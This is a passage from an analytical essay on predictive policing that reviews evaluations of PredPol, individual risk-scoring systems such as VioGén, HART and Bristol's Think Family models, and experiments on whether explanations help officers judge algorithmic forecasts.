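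The Shreveport trial was unlikely to give a clear answer in any case, because it had only three pairs of districts, each with one treatment district and one control district. If the forecasts were worthless, the treatment district would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight by luck. The trial therefore can't settle whether the forecasts were bad, whether they were no better than an ordinary hotspot map, or whether officers used them too little.

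More location data would help, but researchers can't just compare the boxes that officers visited with those they skipped, because officers choose which boxes to visit. If they prefer boxes where they expect trouble, the visited boxes will have more crime even if every visit prevents some.

### What police presence does in a marked box

Jabri avoided this problem in the unnamed city. Until 20 November 2019, PredPol chose the day shift's boxes from records of assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and reports of gunfire. The police then added residential and commercial burglary, which changed the boxes that officers received. By chance, PredPol's system kept calculating boxes from the original crime types in the background.

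Jabri could therefore compare old-set boxes from before the change, when officers received them, with old-set boxes from after it, when they did not. The algorithm had chosen both in the same way, so they should have had a similar underlying risk. Officers probably didn't notice the change, because their reports had the same heading as before. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Y = βD + δO + ξN + controls

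- Y is the number of crimes in a given box during a given shift.
- O is 1 if the box belongs to the old set for that shift, whether or not officers received it, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the box belongs to the old set and officers received it.
- N is 1 if the box belongs to the new set that officers received after the change.
- The controls include recent crime in the box and everything about it that stays the same over time.

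The weight δ measures how old-set boxes differ from other places, mainly in having more crime. The weight β measures the additional difference when officers receive the box. N is necessary because some old-set boxes were also in the new set, so officers still received them after the change.

When officers received the PredPol boxes, serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per thousand boxes, nearly a third of the average of 9.3. With 24 boxes per shift, a district would see about one fewer crime every two weeks. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding boxes, where it also fell. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 5.8 crimes per thousand boxes to almost none.

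Jabri checked the result with a second method. He trained a neural network to predict which boxes PredPol would mark, then compared boxes just above the threshold for marking with boxes just below it. The estimated reduction in crime was larger than in the first analysis, at about 5.0 incidents per thousand boxes. But the method assumes that the network reproduces PredPol's choices perfectly. The network was right about 92 percent of the time, and Jabri dropped the boxes it got wrong. The second estimate therefore supports the direction of the first result more than its size.

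The city had no data on where patrol cars went either. Jabri cites a rise in reports of gunfire, of about 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand boxes, as indirect evidence that officers visited the boxes. Officers there might hear shots and report them, and residents might be more willing to call if police are nearby. The increase is larger than the average number of such reports in PredPol boxes, 0.49, so the estimate is probably rough.

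These results also provide evidence from a real city about the feedback loop. PredPol chose boxes partly from reports of gunfire, so a visit that produced more of these reports would make the same box more likely to be chosen again. PredPol also used records of robberies and car thefts, but these fell, which would make the box less likely to be chosen again.

To compare arrests by race, Jabri divided each group's change in arrests by the number that would have happened if officers had not received the box. Comparing the raw changes would be misleading because Black residents already had more arrests in these boxes than white residents. Arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people and hardly changed for Black people. This difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019) but only marginally significant for the boxes alone (p = 0.085).

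Traffic incidents, by contrast, seemed to increase when officers received a box, as did arrests of Black people in those incidents, though both increases are only marginally significant. Jabri found no significant change in such arrests for white or Hispanic people. Jabri considers the results consistent with officers enforcing the law more unequally in marked boxes. That is plausible for traffic, where officers have a lot of discretion. It's less clear for violent crime, because arrest figures alone can't show whether officers changed how they treat people or whether different people committed the offences.

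*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports more reassuring results from the Los Angeles trial that compared the software with human analysts. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm selected, but not after adjustment for the higher crime rate there. This doesn't contradict Jabri, who compared boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, instead of comparing two ways of choosing where to patrol.

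### Can a forecast help to justify a stop?

An officer in a marked box may see someone who looks out of place. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio* allows an officer to briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts and not on a hunch. In England and Wales, the usual power to search people for stolen goods or weapons, under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. When Sandhu and Fussey wrote their article, there was no case law on how predictive recommendations fit into these rules.

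In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in an area that officers describe as high in crime is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may consider it together with other facts, in that case a man's sudden flight. A court could treat a forecast the same way.

Probability supports both parts of that rule. Suppose that a marked box has a 4 percent chance of a burglary during a shift, an ordinary box has a 1 percent chance, 200 people pass through each, and each burglary has one burglar. The chance that a random passer-by is the burglar is then 1 in 5,000 in the marked box and 1 in 20,000 in the ordinary one. Neither is close to enough to justify a stop. If an officer sees a man trying door handles, and burglars are a thousand times as likely to do this as other people, the chance that he is a burglar rises to about 17 percent in the marked box and 5 percent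 in the ordinary one. The forecast alone is almost no evidence against a passer-by, but it makes a real difference when combined with suspicious behaviour.

Supporters of using forecasts to help justify stops could add that a forecast is more specific than an officer's word that an area is dangerous. It specifies a block, a shift and sometimes a type of crime, and the software produces it before the stop, so the officer can't invent it afterwards. A defence lawyer could also compare past forecasts with recorded crimes, which is hardly possible with an officer's general impression.

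There are good arguments against using a forecast to justify suspicion. A marked square may not have a high risk of crime, since the software in Philadelphia had to choose three squares even in quiet districts. A forecast of burglary is also no reason to suspect someone of carrying drugs. If an officer cites both the forecast and the area's reputation for crime, a court may count the same police records twice. The officer usually can't explain why the software chose the square, so a judge would need evidence from the developer or the police department.

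The quality of the research behind forecasts also varies by crime. Ferguson (2017) argues in *Policing Predictive Policing* that police departments extended the method from property crime to violent crime without equivalent studies to support it. A court that follows him would give a burglary forecast more weight than a shooting forecast. It would still have to consider that residents, who pass through a marked box every day, would have less protection from stops there than people elsewhere.

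American officers may rarely need to mention a forecast when they justify a stop. Under *Whren v. United States*, a 1996 decision that Jabri cites, a traffic violation can justify a stop even if the officer's real reason is something else. An officer who has come to a forecast box to prevent car thefts can pull over a driver for a broken tail light. The driver and the court may never learn that the officer was there because of a forecast.

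## How officers use risk scores about individuals

A risk score about a person stays in their file, where a detective, a custody sergeant, a neighbourhood officer or a judge may read it months later, whereas a marked square usually disappears from the map after a shift or a week. Depending on who reads it, the same score can prompt a home visit, raise the priority of an arrest warrant, keep a suspect out of a programme that would have spared him prosecution, or determine whether a threatened woman gets an alarm button.

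The consequences of an error also depend on whom the score describes. A score that is too high for a suspect may lead police to pursue someone who would have done nothing, while a victim whose score is too low may go home without protection.

### An English force's ranking of offenders

*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) describes a mid-sized English police force that has scored every suspect and convicted offender in its database since 2016. Marciniak interviewed seven officers there in 2018 while they demonstrated the software, which he calls DataVis.

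The score is the product of two numbers. One is the risk of reoffending, which a decision tree estimates from the number, type and timing of a person's offences in the past two years. The other is a harm score, which the software calculates by giving each type of crime a fixed value, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and adding up these values over the person's whole criminal career.

Two people can therefore have the same score for different reasons. If the first number were a simple probability, someone with three burglaries and a 50 percent chance of reoffending would score 0.5 × 120 = 60. Someone with ten burglaries and a 15 percent chance would also score 0.15 × 400 = 60. An officer trying to prevent the next burglary should probably start with the first person. DataVis lets officers make this distinction because it shows both numbers, along with a recency score for the share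 of the harm that is recent. The first number may be too high for many people, because the developers trained the tree on prolific offenders and the force applies it to everyone.

Officers start by filtering the ranking, for example by area, age, type of offence or release from custody. They already know many of the names at the top. When they don't recognise a name, they open the case files, and sometimes find that the score is misleading. A chief inspector described a woman who appeared on the most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, and the officers took her off the list after reading the records.

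This case is odd because Marciniak writes that the scores count only offences with a conviction or a pending court decision. Either someone had recorded the arrest wrongly or the rule was looser in practice. An offender manager told him that a single tick box determines whether a person is recorded as a suspect or a witness.

The file can also support the score. In one case, police attended a dispute between two brothers and did not treat it as especially serious. DataVis gave the incident a high score, and a colleague who looked into why found that the brother who had made a threat had a history suggesting he might well use a knife. The police then put stricter safeguards in place. All the information had been in their own records, but the officers who attended had missed it.

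Other dangers don't show up in the ranking. A detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threats by post, then found dead animals left for her, and was finally stabbed. DataVis did not clearly show the danger, because the case escalated quickly and had no precedent in the records. Offenders from outside the force's area can also score too low.

Marciniak calls this process co-construction. The officers could do little to change the score except correct the records behind it, but they helped make the list of people the police acted on. Lack of time shortened that list further. The chief inspector said that helping one offender takes three to six months, while new names reach the top every week or two. He had no policy for choosing between them, went by "gut instinct", and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

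He also worried that someone would be held to account if a high-scoring person did something serious and nobody had checked the score. In meetings about resources, officers therefore had to justify ignoring a high score. They could dismiss a score as long as they could say they had checked it. This gives officers a reason to open the file, but it could also lead them to act on weak scores to protect themselves.

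How police responded to a person's score depended on the role of the officer reading it. Detectives looked for high scorers with outstanding warrants, so a man wanted for shoplifting could become a priority because of his other offences. Offender managers and neighbourhood officers could arrange help with drug problems, housing or mental health, or seek a court order banning someone from part of the city. Marciniak is mainly concerned that cuts to social services leave the police with arrests and court orders, the options they control.

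The seven interviewees, whom a manager chose from a list of "power users", were mostly enthusiasts. Marciniak did not observe any meetings. Even these users knew only in general terms how the software calculated the scores, although a spreadsheet on the same platform explained it. They trusted a score when the case file made it plausible. If the force's most active users work this way, less interested colleagues probably check the scores less, but the interviews can't show that.

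### Durham and Chicago

Durham Constabulary in north-east England used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) on suspects in custody. According to Liberty's campaign page *Predictive policing*, the tool was introduced in 2016 and had 34 inputs, including age, gender and postcode. It has also used descriptions such as "cramped houses" and "jobs with high turnover". *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald and colleagues, 2018) reports that 29 of the 34 inputs concerned the suspect's offending history. A random forest used the inputs to predict whether the suspect would commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none in the next two years.

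The custody officer saw this category and could use it when deciding whether to offer Checkpoint, which gave people at moderate risk support and conditions in place of prosecution. Liberty notes that HART's designers made it overestimate risk, which is defensible if missing a dangerous person is the worse error. But a suspect wrongly placed in the high category could lose the chance of Checkpoint. Officers were free to disagree with the category, but Durham does not seem to have published how often they did.

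Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave its users even less guidance. The 2013 pilot ranked people by their risk of involvement in gun violence, based on shared arrests that linked them to homicide victims. The police department sent the names of 426 people to district commanders for some form of preventive action. RAND's evaluation, *Predictions put into practice* by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), compared these 426 people with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

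Saunders and her co-authors suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads in unsolved shootings. If so, they used a list meant to prevent violence as a list of suspects. Another explanation is that people on the list differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't measure. We can't say how often commanders departed from the list, because it named people at risk but came with no recommended actions. By the time Marciniak published his study in 2022, both Chicago and Durham had stopped using their tools.

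### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

VioGén, which Spain introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a man who has assaulted his partner or former partner will do so again. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reports that VioGén had 63,656 active cases at the end of 2020.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how Spanish police use VioGén. When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through a form with her and marks each item as present or not present. One version had 39 items, including earlier violence, the man's jealousy or drug use, and whether the woman was pregnant or financially dependent on him. A formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge, called it a "simple algorithm" but declined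 to disclose it.

The officer then chooses from the protection measures for that level. At the lowest levels, police discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. They repeat the assessment periodically. The form and score also go to prosecutors and judges. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that included interviews with women, found that only 35 percent knew their score.

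In 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, asked a judge to bar her husband from seeing their two daughters. She had taken recordings of his threats to the police, but VioGén had rated her risk as low. The judge refused her request partly because of that rating, although the form assessed the risk of another assault on her, not the risk to the children. Seven months later the husband killed both daughters.

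Officers can raise VioGén's score if they think the risk is higher. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, and Eticas concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". The 95 percent figure is not enough to support that conclusion, because it doesn't separate officers who thought carefully and agreed with the score from those who accepted it without thinking (automation bias). If officers can only raise the score, the figure also includes those who thought it was too high but couldn't lower it.

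Officers also have discretion before the software calculates a score, because they decide how to ask the questions and which boxes to tick. Marciniak cites studies in Britain and Canada in which probation staff changed their answers until the score matched their own judgment. Spanish officers who did this would never need to override VioGén. Forms can also be incomplete because a victim is too afraid to report everything. Ángeles Carmona, who heads a Spanish judicial observatory on domestic violence, recalled a frightened woman who reported only the theft of her car keys and was killed by her husband the next day.

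The override rate would be more informative if somebody compared the number of later assaults in cases where officers changed the score with the number in cases where they left it alone. Eticas (2024) offered the interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry never took it up. A 2017 study by López Ossorio's own team put VioGén's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports the criticism that researchers who work on the system also evaluate it. Research elsewhere has a similar gap. *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* notes that most studies test how well such tools predict, and few look at how officers apply them.

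The 95 percent figure is also older than VioGén's largest revisions. In 2014, a leaked judicial document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their aggressor had a low or non-specific rating. The scale had been built to predict further violence of any severity, not killings specifically. In March 2019, the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, for lethal assaults. It can raise the first score automatically and mark a case for the judge as "of special relevance" or as one with children at risk. The number of high-risk cases then almost doubled. Automatic increases may replace some that officers used to make by hand, so the old override rate may no longer apply. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, examines a later version, VioGén 2, as a system whose recommendations indirectly but significantly affect officers' freedom to decide.

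Accepting a low score remained dangerous after 2019. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, who answered 35 questions at a Madrid police station in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. According to the copy of this report in the AI Incident Database, 83 percent of Spain's 92,000 active cases were rated as having little risk. About 14 percent of the women rated low risk were harmed again, as were 8 percent of those rated negligible risk. An officer who knew these numbers might have treated "low" as a reason for some protection rather than none.

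### What "high risk" means

The label "high risk" can lead officers to overestimate the danger a person poses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people will commit serious violence in the next two years, and a tool flags 600 people as high risk, including 60 of those 100. The other 540 people flagged will not commit serious violence in that period.

| | Will commit serious violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
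| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,360 | 9,400 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 600 people flagged, 540, or 90 percent, will not commit serious violence. An officer who hears that the tool "catches 60 percent of violent offenders" may well think that a flagged person has a 60 percent chance of becoming one. The actual chance is 10 percent, because there are so many more non-violent people that those flagged by mistake outnumber the violent offenders flagged correctly.

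The flag is still informative. Only 40 of the 9,400 people without a flag, about 0.4 percent, will commit serious violence, so a flagged person is over 20 times as likely to do so. A 10 percent chance could justify reading the person's file or offering help, but it would be a poor reason to detain them.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the group the police use the tool on. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were going to commit serious violence, and the tool had the same error rates, it would flag about 1,090 people, and about 55 percent of those flags would be correct. Flags that deserve attention in a unit for repeat violent offenders may be mostly wrong when the force applies the tool to everyone in its database.

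Early tests of a British police tool for predicting gun and knife violence had suggested a success rate in the high 70s. The police stopped developing it after the rate turned out to be below 20 percent, according to the technology news site Futurism, which was summarising a WIRED report.

The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that Avon and Somerset Police scored around 250,000 known offenders from 1 to 100. *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), the force's answer to a public records request, gives figures for models in use. It reports that the general reoffending model has an accuracy of 99.2 percent, a precision of 75.5 percent (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and a recall of 33.9 percent (the share of reoffenders whom the model flags).

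The accuracy figure sounds the best of the three but is the least informative, because a model that flagged nobody would still be 99.0 percent accurate. Together, the three figures imply that only about 1 percent of the people in the test reoffended. Among 10,000 people, the model would flag about 44, be right about 33 of them and miss about 64 others who reoffended.

The force gives a fourth measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, as 0.71. This can't be correct if it comes from the same test as the other three, because the coefficient can't exceed the square root of precision times recall, which here is about 0.51. The figures may come from different tests, or somebody may have made a mistake. Either way, an officer should be cautious about relying on them.

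An officer would need to know what the tool predicts, and over what period, to read "high risk" correctly. A prediction that someone will commit any new offence is weak evidence that they will be violent, and in the force Marciniak studied, a high score could mostly reflect harm done years ago. The officer would also need numbers for the local group, such as "Of 100 people with this flag, about 10 commit serious violence within two years; without it, fewer than 1 in 200 do." The screen should also show how many violent people the tool misses, when it last updated the score, and which records raised the score. This would fit in a few lines, and the officer would not need to understand the algorithm.

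### Bristol's scores for children

*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, June 2026) describes what happened when staff in Bristol stopped believing the scores. The investigation, for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, drew on hundreds of pages that the reporters and their partners obtained through public records requests.

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police set up the Think Family Database in 2016. It covers nearly half a million people and includes police intelligence, mental health records and data on free school meals. A police data scientist led work on models that scored children's risk of sexual exploitation and, later, of criminal exploitation. Council staff who worked with families saw the results. Gary Davies, who ran the project for the council, said most of the children with the highest scores already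 had a social worker.

Then the police wanted one model for all five council areas in their region. They could not get data-sharing agreements with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's data and used only police data. The new scores could use recorded crimes and victims, but not the school and family information used in the old ones. Staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable had disappeared from the list. One wrote that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries.

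One worker used to check all 30 names on the list but largely gave up because it took so much time. Another would not mention the database in a meeting for fear that it was wrong. Council staff described the models as "not fit for operational use", and the council had stopped using both by June 2023. Independent reviewers from Social Finance, a non-profit, found the underlying database useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores its "weakest element". They could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

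Staff here seem to have often gone against the scores, with good reason, because they knew the children. They could see that the results had got worse, but not that a change of data had caused this. Neither the police nor the council appears to have recorded the decision to drop the models. Davies says any effect on families was minimal because his staff never relied on the scores. That is plausible given what the staff said, but nobody can check it now.

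The police also released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, which Eticas reviewed for the reporters. One model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10 percent for more than three years, similar to that of the invented tool above. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated audit had kept running on an old file. If so, the figure is evidence of poor record-keeping but not of harm to anyone.

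The force declined interviews and did not fully answer the reporters' questions. It said it updates or switches off models with problems and was looking for an independent party to review them. The council said analytics had never replaced professional judgment and that the only model it now uses predicts which young people will be out of education, work or training.

John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, spent more than a year trying to find out what the force held on him. The police first refused to say, then confirmed that he was in their Offender Management App. In 2025 they told him he had no score because they had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. He still doesn't know what else the file contains or what officers do with it.

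### Tips from the Border Patrol

One agency can also pass a lead to another, and the lead can reach officers on the road without a visible score. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed in September 2026 that the Border Patrol units mentioned earlier are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The article rests largely on the case of Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped in May.

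The officer told Olson that something was partly covering his licence plate. Police found cannabis products in the car and charged him with driving under the influence. During the exchange of evidence in his case, Olson received a document from the Department of Homeland Security, the Border Patrol's parent department. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes passages in which Border Patrol agent Matthew Phelps wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and had passed this on. A Montana sergeant confirmed in writing that Phelps had told him about a vehicle with signs of possible drug trafficking.

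These documents show that a federal analyst prompted the stop and that the officer gave a different reason at the roadside. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* calls this parallel construction, which means creating a separate justification for a stop or search to hide the original source. Unlike most drivers in that position, Olson learned what had prompted the stop, because the criminal case against him produced the document. A driver who is searched and released would not normally receive one.

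It is less clear how much prediction was involved. The quoted passages describe a person reviewing databases and mention no algorithm or score. Cushing (2026) assumes in *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* that software flags unusual transactions in bulk, but offers no document to support this. Joseph Cox, who wrote the 404 Media report, said in an NPR interview that the analyst had looked at Olson's finances and criminal history (*A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security*, WVIA, 2026).

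There is some evidence that the Border Patrol does this more widely. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the agency monitored millions of drivers and had people stopped because of their routes. Cox mentioned a driver in Texas from that reporting who had done nothing wrong but whose car police searched aggressively. We can't tell from Olson's case how often tips are right, because nobody has published the number of tips or what the searches found.

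Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, told 404 Media that its "intelligence-informed analysis" complies with the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements. It declined to discuss its methods, data sources or targeting criteria, saying that disclosure could endanger operations and people. It also would not say whether it had a warrant for the financial data or whether it has teams beyond the two that 404 Media identified, near Spokane in Washington and Laredo in Texas. In *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, the American privacy organisation EPIC calls on lawmakers to restrict the practice.

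## Whether explanations help police judge forecasts

Kyle Olson found out why police had stopped him only because his case went to court. Officers who receive a forecast often don't know the reason for it either, and several research groups have tested whether an explanation helps them judge the forecast.

An explanation may make officers trust the software more, but that is only an improvement if the software is reliable. Suppose officers act on 60 percent of forecasts without explanations and 80 percent with them, and both rates are the same for sound forecasts and for forecasts based on a miscoded burglary. The explanations have then made officers more trusting but no better at judging forecasts. Researchers call the aim appropriate trust or appropriate reliance. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe it as neither stubbornly rejecting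 recommendations nor complacently accepting them. Ideally, they write, an explanation gives officers grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation.

Officers can't judge a burglary forecast by whether a burglary follows, because even when the forecast is sound, the week usually passes without one. To spot a bad forecast, they have to notice that it relies on wrong or outdated information or leaves out something they know.

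### Three ways to explain one forecast

An invented model shows how the main types of explanation differ. It estimates a quarter's burglary risk for the coming week, in percent:

risk = 0.5 + 1.0 × R + 0.2 × E + 0.3 × M

- R is the number of burglaries in the past 14 days.
- E is the number of burglaries in the 12 months before that.
- M is 1 if there is a motorway junction within two kilometres, and 0 otherwise.

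The police mark every quarter whose risk is at least 3 percent. One quarter near a junction had two burglaries in the past 14 days and five in the year before, so its risk is 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 3.8 percent, and the police mark it.

A feature-importance explanation ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to the forecast. Here the recent burglaries come first with 2.0 points, then the older burglaries with 1.0 and the junction with 0.3.

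A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. With one recent burglary instead of two, the risk would have been 2.8 percent and the quarter would have stayed unmarked. The same would have been true with two recent burglaries but none in the year before. Both explanations are correct, so the software has to show one or several. Removing the junction would change nothing, because the risk would still be 3.5 percent.

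A minimal-condition explanation lists a few facts that are enough to produce the result, whatever the other inputs are. In this model, two recent burglaries and at least three older ones lead to a mark with or without a junction (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 3.1).

An analyst then reads the reports and discovers that one of the two recent burglaries was a man smashing his brother's piggy bank. She can see immediately from the counterfactual that the mark depends on this case, while the ranking shows only that recent burglaries mattered most. The minimal conditions no longer apply, but that doesn't prove the mark should be removed, because a quarter with one recent burglary and eight older ones would also get a mark.

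None of the three explains why burglars come to the quarter. The counterfactual describes a change in the model's inputs, so it doesn't show that fewer burglaries last year would have kept this week's burglar away. Marcel Robeer, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis at the Dutch police's AI lab, says in Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms* that explainable AI often "shows which correlations exist, but not why they exist".

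The invented model is simple enough that anyone can calculate its explanations exactly, but for a random forest, software has to estimate them. LIME, a common method for feature importance, creates many slightly altered versions of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Other programs search for counterfactuals or minimal conditions in a similar way. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's innovation lab write in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* that no known method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works. They still consider such methods the most promising way to make AI understandable to police, provided users first learn more about AI.

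Specialists can also use counterfactuals to find faults in a model. Robeer gives the example of a system that flags a message as a threat. If a data scientist removes the capital letters or the exclamation mark and the system no longer flags the message, something is wrong with the model. Robeer built his software for police data scientists, who have time to run hundreds of such tests, whereas an officer at a briefing has to decide about one forecast.

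### A one-sentence reason for Dutch officers

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested very short explanations on Dutch police officers in 2021. Four local departments forwarded an online survey to about 400 officers with street-level experience. Of these, 124 completed at least one of three scenarios, giving 294 answers.

The task was to cut off fleeing suspects, which only partly resembles forecasting crime. In the burglary scenario, two offenders had fled north on a scooter with a German number plate, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for them. One was on the fastest route to the German border, which matched what officers had said in earlier interviews. The other went against their judgment. The survey randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for the first place was that it was on the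 quickest way to Germany, and the reason for the second was that burglary suspects often flee along quiet roads.

The officers chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages for all three scenarios.

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Went against officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

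Officers' trust was about 0.38 points higher when a recommendation matched their own judgment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Giving a reason raised trust by about 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40, so reasons may have had no effect or one about as large as that of agreement. The increase came from recommendations that went against the officers' judgment, where a reason should be most useful, but the difference in the effect of reasons between the two kinds of recommendation was not statistically significant either. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find a small effect, but they doubt that it would matter much in practice.

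Even unexplained recommendations that went against officers' judgment scored 4.73 for trust, well above the middle of the scale, so the article goes too far in concluding that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The article doesn't report how often officers followed each kind of recommendation, but officers with more trust were more likely to go where the system told them. According to its regression, an officer with a trust score of 5 had about a 58 percent chance of doing so, and an officer with a score of 6 about 63 percent. An extra 0.38 points of trust would therefore change only about two choices in a hundred. Agreement with officers' own judgment probably affected choices more directly, since an officer who would have gone to the border road anyway can follow the recommendation without trusting it.

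The pattern that Selten and colleagues call confirmation bias may simply be good reasoning. Suppose an officer and the system are choosing between two places, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they pick the same place, it has about an 84 percent chance of being right. When they disagree, each place has a 50 percent chance, so a sensible officer would trust the system more when it agrees with her. She would be biased if she gave the system's choice less than a 50 percent chance when they disagreed. The study can't show whether officers did this, because its scenarios had no right answer.

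For the same reason, the study can't show whether explanations improved anybody's judgment. The officers may also have learned little from the explanations, which the researchers had based on feedback from police. Many participants probably already knew that burglars like quiet roads. The officers also still had the information about the German number plate, which is good evidence for the border road.

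### Twelve retired officers and 180 lay users

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran an experiment that did have right answers. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers, because serving officers were hesitant to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act. They also recruited 180 lay users through a crowdsourcing website. Each participant got one of four versions: no explanation, text, visuals, or both text and visuals.

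In each of eight rounds, participants chose a hotspot on a map for a police patrol. They first read notes about how much experience they supposedly had in the area, what was in their diary and what the intelligence department knew. Then a simulated AI assistant picked a hotspot, and they made their final choice. They gained ten points for a correct choice and lost ten for a wrong one, but learned their score only at the end. The text explanation gave a confidence score, the percentage each main factor contributed, a similar past case and a weather forecast.

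No format improved appropriate trust in either group. The retired officers who saw the hybrid version reported more trust than those who saw the other versions, with an average of 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but they did not make better decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues find this worrying, and I agree it would be if the difference held up. However, the 12 officers were split into four groups, so only about three saw the hybrid version, and the article reports no significance test for the difference. Among the 180 lay users, the format had no detectable effect on trust.

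Lay users did rate the hybrid and visual explanations as more useful than no explanation. It's hard to say what this means, since the comparison group had seen no explanations to rate. The reported size of the effect is also wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues give a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the format accounts for, of 0.2. Their own test result, F(3,1436) = 4.35, leads to a much smaller number:

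η² = (4.35 × 3) / (4.35 × 3 + 1436) ≈ 0.009

The format therefore accounted for about 0.9 percent of the variation instead of 20 percent. The 1,436 in the formula also shows that the calculation treated the 1,440 ratings as independent, although 180 people gave eight each. Someone who likes the explanation in the first round will probably like it in the second too, so the data contain less information than 1,440 independent ratings would, and the result looks more certain than it is.

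The design has a bigger problem. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance in which rounds the AI would be right and in which the notes would point to the right hotspot. They also rated the trustworthiness of the AI and the participant as high or low for each round, based on the available location data and on the notes. The table compares these ratings with the right answers.

| Rating in that round | AI was right | Notes were right |
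|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 4 rounds | 4 of 4 rounds |
| Low | 2 of 4 rounds | 1 of 4 rounds |

The AI's rating did not indicate whether the AI was right. If the confidence score in the explanations followed that rating, studying it could not have helped participants decide whether to follow the AI. The rating of the notes was informative. A participant who followed the notes when they mentioned long experience, and otherwise followed the AI, would have got six of the eight rounds right. The retired officers averaged four and the lay users three. Both groups could have done better, mainly by paying attention to the notes.

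One of the measures could also count trust in the AI as appropriate when the AI was wrong. It counted trust as appropriate if participants believed the AI was better than they were, the AI's rating was at least as high as theirs, and they chose the AI. In the fourth round, both ratings were high, but the AI was wrong and the notes were right, so a participant who sent the patrol to the wrong place could still be counted as showing "appropriate trust".

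The experiment can't show that explanations fail to help people spot bad forecasts, because these explanations probably contained no signs that a forecast was bad. The participants' comments are more informative. Twelve lay users said that if an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. Half of the retired officers said they followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. One of them valued an explanation because it mentioned a military unit in the area, which meant the police would need to plan a joint operation. This officer used the explanation to decide how to carry out the patrol, and the experiment didn't measure that kind of use.

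### An explanation tool for SKALA

Beer and colleagues tried out explanations with people who work with real forecasts. They adapted an existing explanation tool over six months of regular meetings with the team behind SKALA, the forecasting system in North Rhine-Westphalia. An analyst could click on a quarter on a map, see its ten most important attributes and choose from a list of questions, such as which attribute had mattered most. The tool gave feature-importance, counterfactual and minimal-condition explanations in short written answers. Four analysts in three police departments each used it for about an hour, without a set task, then discussed it in an interview.

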